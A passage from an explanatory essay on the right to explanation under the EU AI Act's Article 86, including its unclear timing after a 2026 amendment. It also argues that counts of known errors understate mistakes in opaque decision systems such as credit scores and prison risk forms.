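The Court treats the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation, which is meant to let people give their view and contest the decision. In the loan example, the applicant with the mistyped number mainly needs the right to see and correct her data. The explanation matters more to the second applicant, whose data were correct but whose new job counted against him.

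This right covers decisions that a machine takes alone, while Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers some that people take with a machine's help. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's credit and their eligibility for public benefits.

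As written, the law already gives people the right to an explanation under Article 86, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except for parts that have their own dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and the amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for it.

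But Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those the amendment postponed. One could argue that a credit scoring system is already high-risk because Annex III lists it, or that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act does not specify which reading is right.

Another provision makes the second reading more likely to prevail in practice. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules take effect in December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. If this exemption covers Article 86, every credit score and benefits formula in use today is exempt for now. Organisations that use systems designed for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Someone whom a bank refuses in December 2026 would do better to start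 with the data protection rights in the Austrian case than to rely on Article 86 alone.

Opinions differ about how much Article 86 will add once it clearly applies. The consumer federation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc expects its practical effect to be limited because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the older right. The article grants a right to an explanation but not to a correction. A prisoner in Rodríguez's position could have used it to learn that his misconduct score was a main element of the board's decision, which the board had already told him, but not to make anyone rerun the score.

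### Errors that leave no record

Rodríguez's case became public because he read his form closely, knew men with similar histories, wrote to several lawyers and reached one who was also a writer. Without any one of these, nobody outside the prison would have heard of the error. A prisoner whose evaluator wrongly ticked "no" had good reason not to report the error. Cases like this prove that such errors happen and show how one person's attempt to correct one failed, but they can't show how many forms have a wrong answer to question 19.

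Counting known errors is a poor way to compare systems, because the count depends on how many errors people notice as well as how many the system makes. Suppose a black box makes 200 errors a year and people notice 5% of them, while an interpretable system makes 100 and people notice 40%. People would know of 10 errors by the black box and 40 by the interpretable system, but 190 of the black box's errors would go unnoticed, compared with 60 of the interpretable system's. A system with no known errors may be very accurate, or nobody may be able to tell when it is wrong.

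Organisations also choose what to disclose. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical faults like the one in Allegheny County are not uncommon, but organisations are rarely open about them. Allegheny County may therefore have been more careful than counties with no recorded faults. It also let researchers study what its staff had done, so the record includes percentages as well as a description of events.

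Measuring how common errors are requires checking cases that nobody complained about. The credit-report study invited consumers at random, although few accepted and they could report only the mistakes they recognised. The Allegheny County study recalculated past scores, which reveals a wrong score even if no caller, parent or member of staff suspected it. A prison service could have a second evaluator fill in a random sample of forms and count how often the answers differ. None of these checks would reveal a badly chosen weight, because recalculating with the same formula repeats the mistake.
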